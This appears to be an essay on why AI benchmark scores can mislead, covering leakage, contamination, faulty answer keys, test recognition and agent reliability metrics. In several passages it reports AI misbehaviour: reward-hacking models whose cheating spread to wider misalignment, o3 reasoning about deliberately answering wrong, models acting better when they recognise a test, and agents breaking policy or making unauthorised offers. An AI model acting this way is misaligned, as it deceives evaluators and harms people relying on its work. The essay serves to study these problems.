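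Ordinary safety training then made the model behave well in conversation, but it still misbehaved in some tasks where it acted as an agent. Telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable in this setting worked better. It still cheated, but the wider misbehaviour fell by 75 to 90 percent. This is good evidence that the wider misbehaviour depends on what the cheating implies about the model's role. The experiment does not show how often the problem arises by accident, because the researchers supplied the cheats and chose tasks that were vulnerable to them.

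The breadth of the effect is also easy to exaggerate. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) describes it as broad but uneven, with results that vary between questions, so the 20 percent in the original experiment is not a rate for ordinary conversations. Zhang and colleagues also tried different learning schedules, hoping to find a model that learned the narrow task equally well but stayed better aligned elsewhere. They found no strong example, so developers probably can't rely on adjusting the schedule to avoid the problem.

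The score on the narrow task won't reveal this fault, since the model is learning that task well. Developers need to test each saved version on a fixed set of unrelated questions and agent tasks, and compare the results with those from before the fine-tuning. Testing Anthropic's model through conversation alone would have missed much of its misbehaviour. Zhang and colleagues found that a model's internal activity on a question before fine-tuning could help predict how well aligned its answer would be afterwards. If that holds for larger models, developers could use it to choose which questions to watch most closely.

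## Why a good test score can mislead

A high score on a narrow coding task can be accurate, but a developer may be wrong to take it as evidence of good behaviour in general. *Test validity* is the degree to which a score supports the conclusion someone draws from it, so it depends on the conclusion as well as the score.

Validity differs from statistical *precision*. A score is precise if it would change little when the team repeated the test on another sample of the same kind. Kapoor and Narayanan (2023), in *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, describe a model for predicting civil wars whose test data included only 11 outbreaks. Its AUC was 0.85, but the 95 percent confidence interval ran from 0.66, not far above guessing, to 0.95. More outbreaks would have narrowed that range, but more X-rays from the same sources would not have made the test valid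 for the COVID-19 models that relied on letter markers.

People usually want to use a test score to make a decision. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) divides that reasoning into three steps: from the score to an ability, from the ability to usefulness in real work, and from usefulness to safe use. Leakage, contamination and wrong answer keys undermine the first step. A test that differs too much from the real work undermines the other two.

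### Leakage

*Leakage* occurs when a model is trained or tested with information it would not have in real use. Kapoor and Narayanan distinguish eight types. The examples below concern a hypothetical model that predicts high blood pressure, although the medication example comes from a published study.

| Type | Example |
|---|---|
| No test set | The team scores the model on the patients it trained on |
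| Joint preprocessing | The team fills gaps in the records using averages over all patients, including the test patients |
| Joint feature selection | The team picks the most predictive blood markers from all the data, then sets test patients aside |
| Duplicates | The same record is in both the training and the test data |
| Illegitimate feature | The model knows who takes blood-pressure drugs |
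| Temporal leakage | The model trains on records from 2024 and "predicts" 2022 |
| Dependent samples | One visit by a patient is in the training data and another is in the test data |
| Sampling bias | The team leaves borderline patients out of the test |

Joint feature selection, which uses the training and test data together to choose features, can produce a good test score even when none of the features has predictive value. Suppose a team has 20 test patients, half of them ill, and 1,000 yes-or-no markers that are as random as coin flips. The chance that a given marker matches the diagnosis in at least 16 of the 20 patients is about 0.6 percent. About six useless markers will therefore look at least 80 percent accurate, and a team that uses these patients to choose its markers will select them.

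Kapoor and Narayanan found 22 papers, from 17 scientific fields, that identified leakage in 294 papers. By May 2024, their running list, Princeton University's *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, covered 648 papers in 30 fields. These are counts of known cases and can't be turned into a rate, because nobody sampled the papers at random. The true number is probably higher, because most reviewers read the papers without checking the code.

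Kapoor and Narayanan also examined how leakage had affected results in research on predicting civil war. They found 12 papers that tested their models on separate data and shared complete code and data. Four had leakage, and they were the only four that claimed complex machine-learning models beat logistic regression, a much older and simpler statistical method. Three had mishandled *imputation*, the filling of gaps in data with estimates, and the other had used features that were proxies for the outcome. Imputation can cause leakage when, for example, software estimates a country's missing income for one year from every other column, including the one that records whether war broke out. The estimate then depends partly on the outcome the model is supposed to predict.

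With the errors corrected, the complex models did no better than logistic regression in three of the four papers. In the fourth, their lead in AUC shrank from 0.14 to 0.01. Leakage had inflated the simple models' scores too, but the complex models fitted the false patterns more easily.

The usual remedy in forecasting is a *time-based split*, in which the team trains the model on data up to some date and tests it on later data. This works only if the team also fills in missing values and selects features without looking at the later data. The split does not remove a proxy for the outcome, which would leak the answer in later years too. Deciding whether a feature is legitimate requires knowledge of the subject, such as that doctors prescribe a drug after the diagnosis. Kapoor and Narayanan therefore propose that researchers answer 21 questions about how they separated their data and chose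 their features. They report that these questions would have exposed the errors in all four civil-war papers, though they already knew the errors when they tried this.

### Contamination

*Contamination* is leakage that happens when a language model trains on test items or their answers. The questions in many benchmarks are published on the web, where developers collect training text. Removing a benchmark's own files from the training data may not prevent this, because the material used to build the benchmark is also on the web.

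SWE-bench Verified, a widely used coding benchmark, is an example. Each of its 500 problems comes from a real bug report in one of 12 public software projects. The model gets the report and the code from before the repair, and it passes if its changes satisfy tests it cannot see. But the original repair and the release notes describing it are public. Partly for this reason, OpenAI announced in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) that it had stopped reporting scores on the benchmark.

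OpenAI tested GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash for contamination by using GPT-5 to probe them. GPT-5 was given the details of each problem, including the original fix, and had 15 turns to elicit memorized details from each model. A judge model rated how much the responses revealed, and for the strongest cases another judge checked that GPT-5's prompts had not given away the answer. All three tested models reproduced the original fix or exact details of the problem for some tasks. Gemini 3 Flash, given little more than a problem's identification number, produced the full fix with the correct line numbers.

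Reading a model's reasoning can also reveal contamination. In one problem, the hidden tests require a parameter called `edit_only`, which the bug report doesn't explicitly ask for. While working on this problem, GPT-5.2 recalled from the software's later history that a parameter of that name existed. A skilled programmer who didn't know this could write a working fix and still fail the tests.

OpenAI's audit of the tests suggests that this was not an isolated case. At least six engineers reviewed each of 138 problems that an earlier model, o3, had not consistently solved in 64 attempts. They found serious flaws in 59.4 percent of these problems. In 35.5 percent, the tests required a particular way of writing the repair, and in 18.8 percent they checked for features that the problem description did not mention. The 59.4 percent applies only to these hard problems and amounts to about 82 problems,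 or 16 percent of the whole benchmark. Still, the best score had risen only from 74.9 to 80.9 percent in six months, so much of the remaining room for improvement was in problems where remembering the answer could matter more than skill.

Neither way of detecting contamination measures how many points it adds to a model's score. Questioning a model may also fail to reveal something useful it learned from a test item.

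The remedy is to use private or newly written questions. *TheoPhysEval* (2026) used 50 unpublished research-level problems contributed by physicists. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, working as an agent, got 98 percent of the final answers right. It could search the literature, but the problems weren't in it. An agent with web access can look up published answers during a test, even if they weren't in its training data. Kirgis and colleagues cite cybersecurity agents that found the solutions to their challenges in blog posts.

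New test questions become less useful once published, so a benchmark's makers have to keep writing more. Private questions stay useful longer, but outsiders cannot check them for mistakes.

### Wrong answer keys

In tau-bench, a benchmark for customer service, an agent talks to a simulated customer, follows a written policy and makes changes in a company's database. Software then compares the result with an answer key. *SABER* (Cuadron, Yu and colleagues, 2025) found that many of the keys were wrong. In one airline task, the policy allows compensation for a delay only after the agent has changed or cancelled the reservation. The customer wants neither, but the key requires the agent to send a $150 certificate, so an agent that follows the policy fails.

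A later version, tau2-bench, has a similar problem. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) describes a customer who cancels two flight reservations and asks what the other upcoming flights cost. The agent found two, at $402 and $306, and correctly answered $708. The grading software marked the reply wrong because it did not contain "1628", a total that included the cancelled reservations.

Cuadron and colleagues found errors in 24 of the 50 airline tasks in tau-bench, according to *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026), which used only the other 26 to measure agents' reliability. Princeton University's *Benchmark* pages give results for 13 agents on both versions. The agents' average accuracy rises from 44 percent on all 50 tasks to 62 percent on the 26 sound ones, and the top score rises from 59 percent to 83 percent.

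Average calibration, the agreement between an agent's stated confidence and how often it is right, also rose from 0.54 to 0.68 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Suppose an agent is 90 percent confident on every task and solves 23 of the 26 sound ones. Its success rate is 88 percent, so its confidence is about right. If it is then marked wrong on the other 24 tasks because their answer keys are incorrect, its success rate drops to 46 percent and it looks badly overconfident, although its behaviour has not changed.

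Wrong answer keys may not explain the whole rise in accuracy, since the dropped tasks may also have been harder. The averages imply that the agents passed about a quarter of the dropped tasks. Some of these passes may be worse than failures, because an agent has to break the company's policy to pass a task like the certificate one.

Kirgis and colleagues audited the same 50 tasks without knowing of the earlier work and found faults in 25: nine keys that conflicted with the policy, eight ambiguous instructions, and eight database or grading errors. The close agreement suggests that the problem is not just one team's strict reading. But they started with tasks that almost every agent failed or that better agents failed more often than weaker ones. This method finds keys that reject right answers but can easily miss keys that accept wrong ones. *Veritas* (2026) reports the latter fault in tau2-bench.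 In 24 airline tasks, the reference solution changes nothing in the database, so the check cannot distinguish a correct run from one in which the agent does nothing.

The obvious remedy is an *answer audit*, in which experts recheck the answer keys, and running a do-nothing agent is an easy addition. Audits still miss a lot. Three experts independently reviewed each candidate problem before OpenAI released SWE-bench Verified in 2024, but in 2026 OpenAI's engineers again found the flaws that this review was meant to remove.

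Auditing also gets harder as models improve. GPT-6 Astra missed only one of the 50 problems in *TheoPhysEval*. When a model is that accurate, a disagreement with the answer key may well be due to an error in the key, and only an expert in the subject can tell. Anyone who rechecks the key only when a strong model disagrees with it will correct the errors that lower the model's score and leave those that raise it. A fair audit also has to recheck a random sample of the answers marked right.

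### Tests that differ from the real task

A clean test with a perfect answer key can still measure the wrong thing. A test has *construct validity* if it measures the quality people take it to measure, such as skill at customer service. Kirgis and colleagues examined this by reading hundreds of agent logs, the step-by-step records of what agents did, and by reviewing published evaluations. They cite a finding that project maintainers would reject about half of the solutions that pass SWE-bench. The tests check whether the code works, but maintainers also have to read it and keep it working for years.

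One example comes from tau-bench, which tests AI agents with simulated customers. Real customers push for refunds that the policy forbids, but only some of the simulated ones do. Researchers took 13 sound tasks in which the customer pushes and counted how often each agent gave in. Two older models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4 Turbo, scored about the same on solving a task in all five attempts, but GPT-4 Turbo was roughly four times as likely to break the policy under pressure. An airline that chose between them by the main score would have missed this difference, which was likely to cost it money.

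A poor match between the test and real use can also make a system look worse than it is. On some benchmarks, errors in using the supplied tools account for half or more of failed tasks, and adding missing tools often raises scores by more than 10 percent. A company that provides better tools may get better results than the benchmark suggests.

A test on which an AI system scores almost perfectly may cover only part of a job. *TheoPhysEval* supports the conclusion that agents can carry out well-defined calculations across theoretical physics. It also discusses why agents had not yet led breakthroughs in that field. A physicist has to decide which calculations are worth doing, but the test specifies them in advance.

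A company uses a test to predict how an agent will perform in the company's own work, so a score can mislead if the agent passed by using a shortcut that won't be available there. For example, some coding agents have passed by finding the later fix for a bug in a project's saved history, but a company with a new bug has no such fix on record. Some people argue that only results matter, so an agent that succeeds through an unexpected shortcut has still shown ability. They are partly right, because finding a shortcut can take skill. Kirgis and colleagues recommend reading logs to find cases where agents passed this way. Reading many logs requires using other models as judges, and people then have to check those models' decisions.

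The most direct remedy is a *field trial*, in which a limited number of real users do real work with the system while the team records the results. This leaves much less doubt about whether the test resembles the job. But there is usually no answer key, mistakes affect real people, and a short trial with willing users may never produce the rare case that causes the worst harm. A trial with real users also did not prevent OpenAI from releasing its sycophantic update.

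### Models that recognise a test

A realistic test can mislead if the model recognises that it is being tested and behaves differently. A model can recognise a test it has never seen from details of the setting, such as an invented company name or a database with only five customers. This differs from contamination, which involves remembering a particular item.

Suppose a model recognises a fraction $r$ of test cases. It behaves well with probability $g$ when it recognises a test and with probability $u$ when it does not. Its expected score is

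$$rg + (1-r)u$$

If $r$ is 0.9, $g$ is 0.99 and $u$ is 0.80, the score will be about 97 percent. But if the model treats ordinary requests as real, it will behave well in only 80 percent of them. Running ten times as many tests would measure the 97 percent more precisely, but it would not help the team discover the 80 percent figure. Even if the model recognises tests, the score is right whenever $g$ equals $u$, but the team cannot confirm that they are equal using tests the model recognises.

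The effect can also lower a score. Kirgis and colleagues cite a log in which OpenAI's o3 reasoned that it would be penalised for doing too well on physics questions and should answer incorrectly on purpose. If a model did this on a test for dangerous abilities, it would look safer than it is.

*Closing the AI Trust Gap* (Papakonstantinou, Canca and colleagues, 2026) argues that this problem grows as models become more capable, and reports that the evaluation organisation METR no longer considers testing before release sufficient on its own. The paper, which makes the case for independent certification, supports the concern but gives no figure for how often models change their behaviour.

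Developers can make tests harder to recognise by building them from records of real work, and can compare a model's behaviour in those tests with its behaviour after release. Neither step guarantees that $g$ equals $u$. A capable model may notice a clue that the testers overlooked, and may not mention it in its written reasoning.

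## Measuring reliability separately from accuracy

Suppose a test has none of these problems, and two agents each solve 80 percent of its tasks. Agent A always solves the same 80 percent and always fails the rest. Agent B has an 80 percent chance of solving any task each time it tries. A company can find out which tasks agent A fails and give them to a person, but agent B may fail any task, including one it solved yesterday.

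An accuracy score cannot distinguish these agents. Rabanser and colleagues therefore propose twelve metrics, grouped into consistency, robustness, predictability and safety. They took these groups from practice in aviation, nuclear power and other industries where failures can kill people. They say the metrics measure reliability, but they do not claim to measure the probability of correct service, because agents rarely have an agreed definition of failure or a fixed range of tasks and conditions. The scores mean little without the accuracy score, since an agent that fails every task gets full marks for consistency.

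### Consistency

*Outcome consistency* measures whether repeated attempts at a task end the same way. The tester runs each task several times and turns the share of successes, $p$, into a score for that task:

$$c = (2p - 1)^2$$

An agent's outcome consistency is its average score across all tasks. A task scores 1 if every run succeeds or every run fails, and 0 if half succeed. Agent A scores 1 on all ten tasks. Agent B scores $(2 \times 0.8 - 1)^2 = 0.36$ on each. Its chance of solving a task five times in a row is $0.8^5$, or about 33 percent.

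| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 80% | 80% |
| Outcome consistency | 1 | 0.36 |
| Tasks solved five times out of five | 80% | 33% |
| Tasks solved at least once in five | 80% | over 99.9% |

The score of 0.36 applies only if the tester knows agent B's exact success rate. With only five runs per task, lucky streaks would raise its average score to about 0.49, so a short test makes an erratic agent look steadier than it is.

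According to Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, an earlier version of the consistency formula gave 0 to every task with mixed results. The consistency figures in the preprint are therefore out of date, and the tracker publishes the corrected scores.

*On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) avoids rewarding consistent failure by counting only the share of tasks that an agent solves on every run (the third row of the table).

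Two agents can also reach the same result in different ways. *Trajectory consistency* compares the kinds and order of actions an agent takes on each run, which matters to anyone who has to audit its work. *Resource consistency* compares the cost and time of each run.

### Robustness

*Fault robustness* compares an agent's accuracy when its tools sometimes fail with its accuracy under normal conditions:

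$$R_{\text{fault}} = \min\left(\frac{\text{Acc}_{\text{fault}}}{\text{Acc}_0},\, 1\right)$$

If faults lower an agent's accuracy from 80 to 72 percent, its score is 0.9, the second figure divided by the first. Rabanser and colleagues use the same ratio to measure the effect of changes in the environment, such as a new date format in a database, and in the wording of the request. The ratio doesn't measure overall accuracy, so an agent that solves 20 percent of tasks with or without faults scores 1.

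### Predictability

An agent that knows when it is likely to be wrong can ask for help. To measure *calibration*, the match between stated confidence and success rate, the tester sorts $N$ answers into groups by confidence and compares the average confidence $\bar{c}_b$ in each group with the share $\bar{y}_b$ that were right:

$$P_{\text{cal}} = 1 - \sum_{b} \frac{n_b}{N}\,\big|\bar{y}_b - \bar{c}_b\big|$$

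Here $n_b$ is the number of answers in group $b$. The sum is the *calibration error*, so a score of 1 means this error is zero.

*Discrimination* measures whether the agent is more confident when it succeeds than when it fails. It applies the AUC described earlier to confidence, giving the chance that a randomly chosen success has a higher stated confidence than a randomly chosen failure. Assigning confidence at random would give 0.5.

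An agent can do well on calibration and badly on discrimination, or the reverse. Suppose an agent solves eight tasks out of ten and always reports 80 percent confidence. Its calibration is perfect, but its confidence doesn't show which two answers are wrong. Another agent reports 60 percent confidence on its eight successes and 40 percent on its two failures. Its discrimination is perfect, since a threshold at 50 percent would separate the failures from the successes, but its calibration score is only 0.60.

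Rabanser and colleagues use a third metric, the *Brier score*, as the overall score for predictability. It is 1 minus the average squared difference between confidence and outcome, where a success counts as 1 and a failure as 0. Both of these agents get 0.84, so a company that wants to send doubtful cases to a person should look at discrimination itself.

### Safety

The safety score starts from the share of tasks in which an agent breaks a rule, such as a ban on refunds above the price paid. It then takes account of how serious the violations are:

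$$\text{risk} = P(\text{violation}) \times E[\text{severity} \mid \text{violation}]$$

Severity is 0.25 for a minor violation, 0.5 for a medium one and 1 for a serious one. The safety score is 1 minus the risk. Pan and colleagues give the same formula for risk and warn that most agent failures are harmless but a few are catastrophic.

An average can therefore be misleading. Suppose one agent commits a minor violation in 8 tasks out of 100, and another deletes a customer database in 1 task out of 100. The first has a risk of 0.02 and the second 0.01, so the formula ranks the agent that deletes databases as safer. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of their overall reliability score, which is the unweighted average of the other three groups. They say any decline in safety should count as a breach of a hard limit.

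### What the study found

The study covers 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between March 2024 and May 2026. The agents attempted 165 tasks from GAIA, a benchmark that requires web browsing and work with files, and the 26 tau-bench airline tasks that have sound answer keys. They attempted each task five times. Where possible, the researchers set the models to always choose the most likely next word, which reduces random variation but does not remove it.

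They also had GPT-4o write five paraphrases of each request in the style of hurried users, with typos and abbreviations. In separate runs, they changed data formats or injected a fault into a tool call with probability 0.2, usually a timeout or a server error. After each task, they asked the agent to rate its confidence from 0 to 100.

Overall reliability improved only slightly over 24 months of model releases, rising moderately on tau-bench and barely at all on GAIA. The newest models in the study (GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7) were noticeably more accurate than earlier models, but GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 were no more reliable on GAIA than their predecessors.

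Calibration and compliance with rules improved most. Some of the improvement in calibration may come from higher accuracy alone. If an agent always reports 90 percent confidence, its calibration score rises from 0.40 to 0.90 when its accuracy rises from 30 to 80 percent, even though it is no better at predicting its own mistakes. Discrimination improved on tau-bench but not on GAIA. The most accurate agent on the tracker, at 80.0 percent, has a discrimination score of 0.54, hardly better than guessing.

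Consistency remained weak, with outcome consistency ranging from 0.55 to 0.87 when averaged over the two benchmarks. Agents tended to choose similar kinds of action on each run but in a different order. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models can attempt a task in more ways. Consistency also depends on the kind of task. Princeton University's *Agent* page for GPT-5.5 lists an overall consistency of 0.61 on one benchmark and 0.84 on the other.

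Agents coped better with tool failures than with rephrased requests. Eight of the 15 have a fault-robustness score of 1.00, while scores for rephrasing range from 0.76 to 0.96. But the fault test was mild. In the published pseudocode, the software retries a failed call up to three times, with a 30, 50 and then 70 percent chance of recovery. Only about 2 percent of calls would fail permanently, so the high scores are weak evidence of how agents would cope with a tool that stays broken.

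### Results on newer models

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have since released several stronger models. Two benchmarks from November 2026 ran such models three times on each task.

*CoworkerBench* (Barres, Mekala and colleagues, 2026) simulates a working day in an office job for AI agents, with other AI models playing their colleagues. In one task, an agent at a television station has to reschedule a programme, and it must not offer an advertiser a replacement slot until the sales manager agrees. In three runs, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra passed every check once and made the offer too early twice.

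*ShellBench* (Koc, Washikar and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models on everyday errands, such as choosing a restaurant from conflicting records. It ran the models in up to five *scaffolds*, the software that gives a model its tools and carries out its actions.

| Benchmark and model | Single run | At least once in three | Three out of three |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoworkerBench, GPT-6.2 Astra | 68.2% | 84.0% | 50.0% |
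| ShellBench, GPT-6 Astra | 62.5% | 75.1% | 48.8% |
| ShellBench, average of all models | 42.9% | 59.9% | 26.5% |

If GPT-6.2 Astra failed at random like agent B, it would have solved about 32 percent of the CoworkerBench tasks in all three runs. If it always failed the same tasks, like agent A, the figure would have been about 68 percent. The actual figure is roughly midway between the two. Applying the outcome-consistency formula to the first two rows gives about 0.70 and 0.77, within the range of the older models on the tracker. The comparison is rough because the tasks differ and three runs reveal less inconsistency than five. Barres and colleagues kept only tasks that at least one of four models had failed during development, so ordinary office work may be easier than the benchmark.

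Newer models also behave safely on some attempts and unsafely on others. *BARC-Bench* (2026) ran four models five times on each of 110 tasks in which a harmless request could lead to harm. Claude Fable 5.1, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4 Pro each acted unsafely at least once in five attempts on most tasks, while GPT-6 Astra did better. On ShellBench, 11.2 percent of the attempts that met every requirement for correctness still failed a safety check, so a correct result does not guarantee that the agent worked safely.

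### Would enough capability make this unnecessary?

Rabanser and colleagues argue that developers can count on accuracy alone to make agents reliable only when accuracy is perfect. An agent that always succeeds is perfectly consistent and can truthfully claim complete confidence. Current agents are far from perfect accuracy on realistic tasks, and two equally accurate agents can fail in very different ways, as agents A and B do.

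The objection is stronger than this reply suggests, because accuracy limits how inconsistent an agent can be. Agent B's failures are spread evenly over all tasks, which gives it an outcome consistency of 0.36, the lowest possible at 80 percent accuracy. At 95 percent accuracy the lowest possible score is 0.81, and at 99 percent it is 0.96. On the tracker, the six most accurate agents also have the six highest overall reliability scores. The metrics are therefore less independent of accuracy than Rabanser and colleagues say. According to a review of the preprint on PREreview, the metrics may also be correlated with one another, in which case the overall score counts the same strength twice.

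But 99 percent accuracy may not be enough. An agent with that accuracy that handles 1,000 refund requests a day gets about ten wrong, and the airline still needs to know which ten. In *New Paper*, a post about the preprint, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan estimate that unpredictable failures stop mattering in high-stakes autonomous work only when accuracy reaches 99.9 to 99.999 percent. They doubt that agents based on language models are on track to reach that level.

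The authors also explain in the post how they could be wrong. If the trend in the preprint continued in a straight line, agents would reach full reliability in three years. The authors expect slower progress because they think going from 99 to 99.9 percent will be about as hard as going from 90 to 99. Their guess is reasonable, but two years of results are not enough to show whether progress will slow or continue in a straight line.

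CoworkerBench provides some evidence that capability does not improve every kind of reliability equally. Barres and colleagues compared 15 models' results with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks. The index had a correlation of 0.87 with how often models passed most checks, but only 0.30 for checks on keeping a confidence. More capable models still tended to keep more confidences, but a model's index score was a weak predictor of how often it would do so. In a typical failure, a model refused to reveal a secret but hinted at what it was.

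This result is based on 36 checks. The researchers singled out confidentiality from 22 skills, but the result held up in a statistical test that accounts for that choice. When they excluded the models used to select the tasks and two closely related models, the gap between the correlations shrank and was no longer statistically significant. The result is still a good reason for a company with secrets to test directly whether a model keeps them.

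More reasoning had a similarly uneven effect, leading to 30 percent fewer failures to do something required but only 10 percent fewer failures to refrain from something forbidden.

### When inconsistency is acceptable

People sometimes want varied results. A brainstorming tool that gives the same ideas every time is of little use, and an agent that tries different approaches may get past an obstacle that would stop a more rigid one. Rabanser and colleagues reply that users can weight each metric differently or leave it out.

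This objection hardly applies to outcome consistency, which depends only on whether each run succeeds or fails. A brainstorming tool can produce different ideas each time and still score 1 if the ideas are always useful. Trajectory consistency would penalise that variety, so it makes sense to leave the metric out for creative work.

Inconsistency can be an advantage when right answers are easy to recognise. A programmer with sound tests could run agent B five times and keep a version that passes, which would solve nearly every task. Agent A would still fail the same two tasks out of ten. Repeated attempts are much less useful when the action is a payment or an email, because each attempt has consequences before anyone can check it.

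If users can choose the weights, a seller can choose weights that favour its product. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) prevents this by reporting each metric separately and setting minimum scores before the runs begin. Steady running costs then cannot make up for an agent's poor compliance.

### One scaffold and an AI judge

Rabanser and colleagues used one scaffold for each benchmark and acknowledge that another could produce a different profile. Koc and colleagues show that the effect can be large, at least on accuracy. GPT-6 Astra passed 65.3 percent of attempts in the scaffold Pi and 55.4 percent in Claude Code. For the five highest-scoring models, changing the scaffold typically moved the pass rate by 9.6 points, while changing the model within one scaffold moved it by 7.9. A company that uses a different scaffold should therefore not rely on the tracker's ranking.

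The safety scores depend on GPT-4o, a much older model than the newest agents. It read the record of each run, decided whether the agent had broken a rule and rated how serious the violation was. Evidence from the newer benchmarks suggests that an AI judge needs very specific instructions. In CoworkerBench, a judge with a detailed list of checks agreed with the human reviewers' final verdict on 97.8 percent of the checks. But when Barres and colleagues removed the list and asked five models only whether the agent had handled the day well, four approved more than half of the failed runs. All five approved the runs in which GPT-6.2 Astra made its unauthorised offer.

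GPT-4o had a written list of rules for each benchmark, which should have helped it find violations. Its severity ratings required more open-ended judgement and so deserve less confidence.

A judge can also be too strict. When people rechecked a sample of ShellBench's safety verdicts, they confirmed 81 of 84 passes but only 10 of 17 failures. If an agent rarely breaks rules, a few false alarms like these can make up much of its measured violation rate.

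The confidence scores have a different weakness because they come from asking the agent how confident it is. Rabanser and colleagues chose this method because most users of commercial models have no access to the internal probabilities, which might give a better estimate. Their results therefore describe the warnings a typical user can get, and a developer with full access to the model may get better ones.

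### Agents that act and remember

The four groups of metrics describe how an agent behaves during a task. Pan and colleagues add two more for systems that change things outside themselves or keep a memory, because failures in these systems can keep causing harm after the task ends.

*Recoverability* is the ability to detect, stop, reverse or contain a failure. A team can measure it by the average time to notice a failure, the average time to repair it, and how often attempts to undo an action succeed. For example, two agents might each delete the wrong file once in 100 tasks, but if only one works in a system that keeps deleted files for 30 days, its company can restore them during that time, while the other company loses its files.

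Rabanser and colleagues cover part of this, since their judge rates irreversible damage as more severe. They left out ease of repair as a separate metric because it depends more on the surrounding infrastructure than on the agent. That is sensible for comparing models, but a company deciding whether to use an agent needs to consider the infrastructure too, which it can often improve without changing the model.

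*Governability* is the ability to audit and constrain a system's decisions over time. It matters most for agents with memory. If an agent wrongly records that a customer has proved her identity, it may act on that record consistently and confidently for months. To correct the mistake, someone must be able to trace where the record came from, delete it and find the later decisions that relied on it.

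Neither reliability nor accuracy can make every action reversible. In the television task, GPT-6.2 Astra tried to withdraw one of its offers, but the advertiser had already received it. Software that held emailed offers until the sales manager approved them would have stopped the offer from going out.

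## How much reliability testing can show

An agent whose actions cannot be undone must fail only very rarely, and a company that tests one may see no failures. How much the company can conclude from this about the agent's reliability depends mainly on how long the test runs.

### What a clean record proves

Suppose a system fails each trial with probability $p$, independently of the other trials. Its chance of getting through $n$ trials without a failure is $(1-p)^n$. The *95 percent upper limit* on the failure rate is the value of $p$ at which such a clean run would have only a 5 percent chance:

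$$(1-p)^n = 0.05$$

Taking logarithms gives $n\ln(1-p) = \ln 0.05 \approx -3$. For small $p$, $\ln(1-p)$ is close to $-p$, so

$$p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

After 300 trials without a failure, the 95 percent upper confidence limit on a system's failure rate is 1 percent. A system that failed 1 percent of the time would have only a 5 percent chance of passing all 300 trials, and a worse system would have less. The true failure rate could be far lower than 1 percent, or even zero.

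An agent needs 3,000 successes in a row to support a claim of 99.9 percent reliability, and 300,000 to support a claim of 99.999 percent. A single failure in $n$ trials raises the upper limit on the failure rate from $3/n$ to about $4.7/n$, so the first claim would then take about 4,700 trials.

The trials also have to be independent. If a company runs ten tasks 30 times each, it has 300 results, but if the agent always solves or always fails a given task, the repeat runs add no information. If the agent solves all ten, the company can conclude with 95 percent confidence only that the failure rate is below 26 percent. And if the tasks differ from the real work, that limit doesn't apply to the real work.

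For a system that runs continuously, testers count hours instead of trials, and $t$ hours without a failure support an upper limit of $3/t$ failures per hour. Showing that a system fails less than once in a billion hours would therefore take 3 billion failure-free hours, or about 340,000 years.

### The case against proving ultra-high reliability by testing

Civil aviation commonly requires airliners to have less than one catastrophic failure condition per billion hours. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, calculate that at this rate a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would still have about a 10 percent chance of at least one such failure in 30 years.

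They and Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, concluded that testing cannot show that complex software meets such a target. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Some systems must fail less than about once in a billion hours.
2. A failure-free test cannot support a failure rate much lower than one divided by its length.
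3. Nobody can test a system for billions of hours before putting it into service.
4. No other available evidence makes up the difference.
5. So nobody can show in advance that such a system is reliable enough.

Testing many copies at once does not shorten the test enough to make it practical. Butler and Finelli consider a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour mission. With 10,000 copies running, the expected wait for the first failure is still 114 years, and they thought such systems usually cost too much to test more than ten copies.

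The result doesn't depend on choosing 95 percent confidence. Littlewood and Strigini ask what someone with no prior opinion should expect after seeing a program run for $t_0$ hours without failing:

$$P(\text{no failure in the next } t \text{ hours}) = \frac{t_0}{t_0+t}$$

After 1,000 clean hours, the program has an even chance of failing within the next 1,000.

Most replies to the argument dispute its fourth premise. A manufacturer might point out that its development methods have always produced reliable systems. Littlewood and Strigini again assume no prior opinion, and put the chance that the next product will succeed after $n$ successes at $(n+1)/(n+2)$. After ten successes in a row, the next product would still have a 1 in 12 chance of failing. This formula is crude, and engineers may know enough about a new product to justify more confidence. But engineers who believe after a 1,000-hour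 test that a system will probably run for a million hours must essentially have believed it before the test.

Proof is a better reply, because it can cover every input without testing any of them. A proof may contain a mistake, though better tools reduce that risk. The harder problem is that a proof applies to a formal description of the system and its surroundings, and that description may be wrong. A proof that Uber's software followed its specification would not have protected a pedestrian whom the specification did not cover.

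Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, add that good development practice and proof are really evidence that a program has no faults. This argument can be useful for a short program that shuts down a nuclear reactor, but it is hard to see how it could help with a trained image classifier that is already known to make mistakes.

They also say the argument doesn't set one numerical limit for all software, since the limit depends on the system and the available evidence. The argument doesn't show that ultra-high reliability is impossible to achieve, either. American telephone switches reportedly met a target of at most three minutes of downtime a year, but people learned this by using them.

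Requirements have nevertheless become stricter. The protection system of Britain's Sizewell B reactor had to fail on no more than one demand in 10 million, and the requirement for the proposed UK EPR reactor was one in a billion. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* notes that the international standard IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing for the most critical software, while recognising that such reliability is difficult to demonstrate that way.

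### Why failure rates cannot simply be multiplied

Engineers often build reliable systems from less reliable parts by adding a backup. Suppose two checkers review an agent's work, and each misses 10 percent of its mistakes. The share that gets past both is

$$P(\text{both miss}) = P(\text{first misses}) \times P(\text{second misses} \mid \text{first misses})$$

If two checkers each miss 10 percent of mistakes, and they do so independently, both will miss $0.10 \times 0.10$, or 1 percent, of all mistakes. If the second checker instead misses half of the mistakes that the first one misses, both will miss $0.10 \times 0.50$, or 5 percent.

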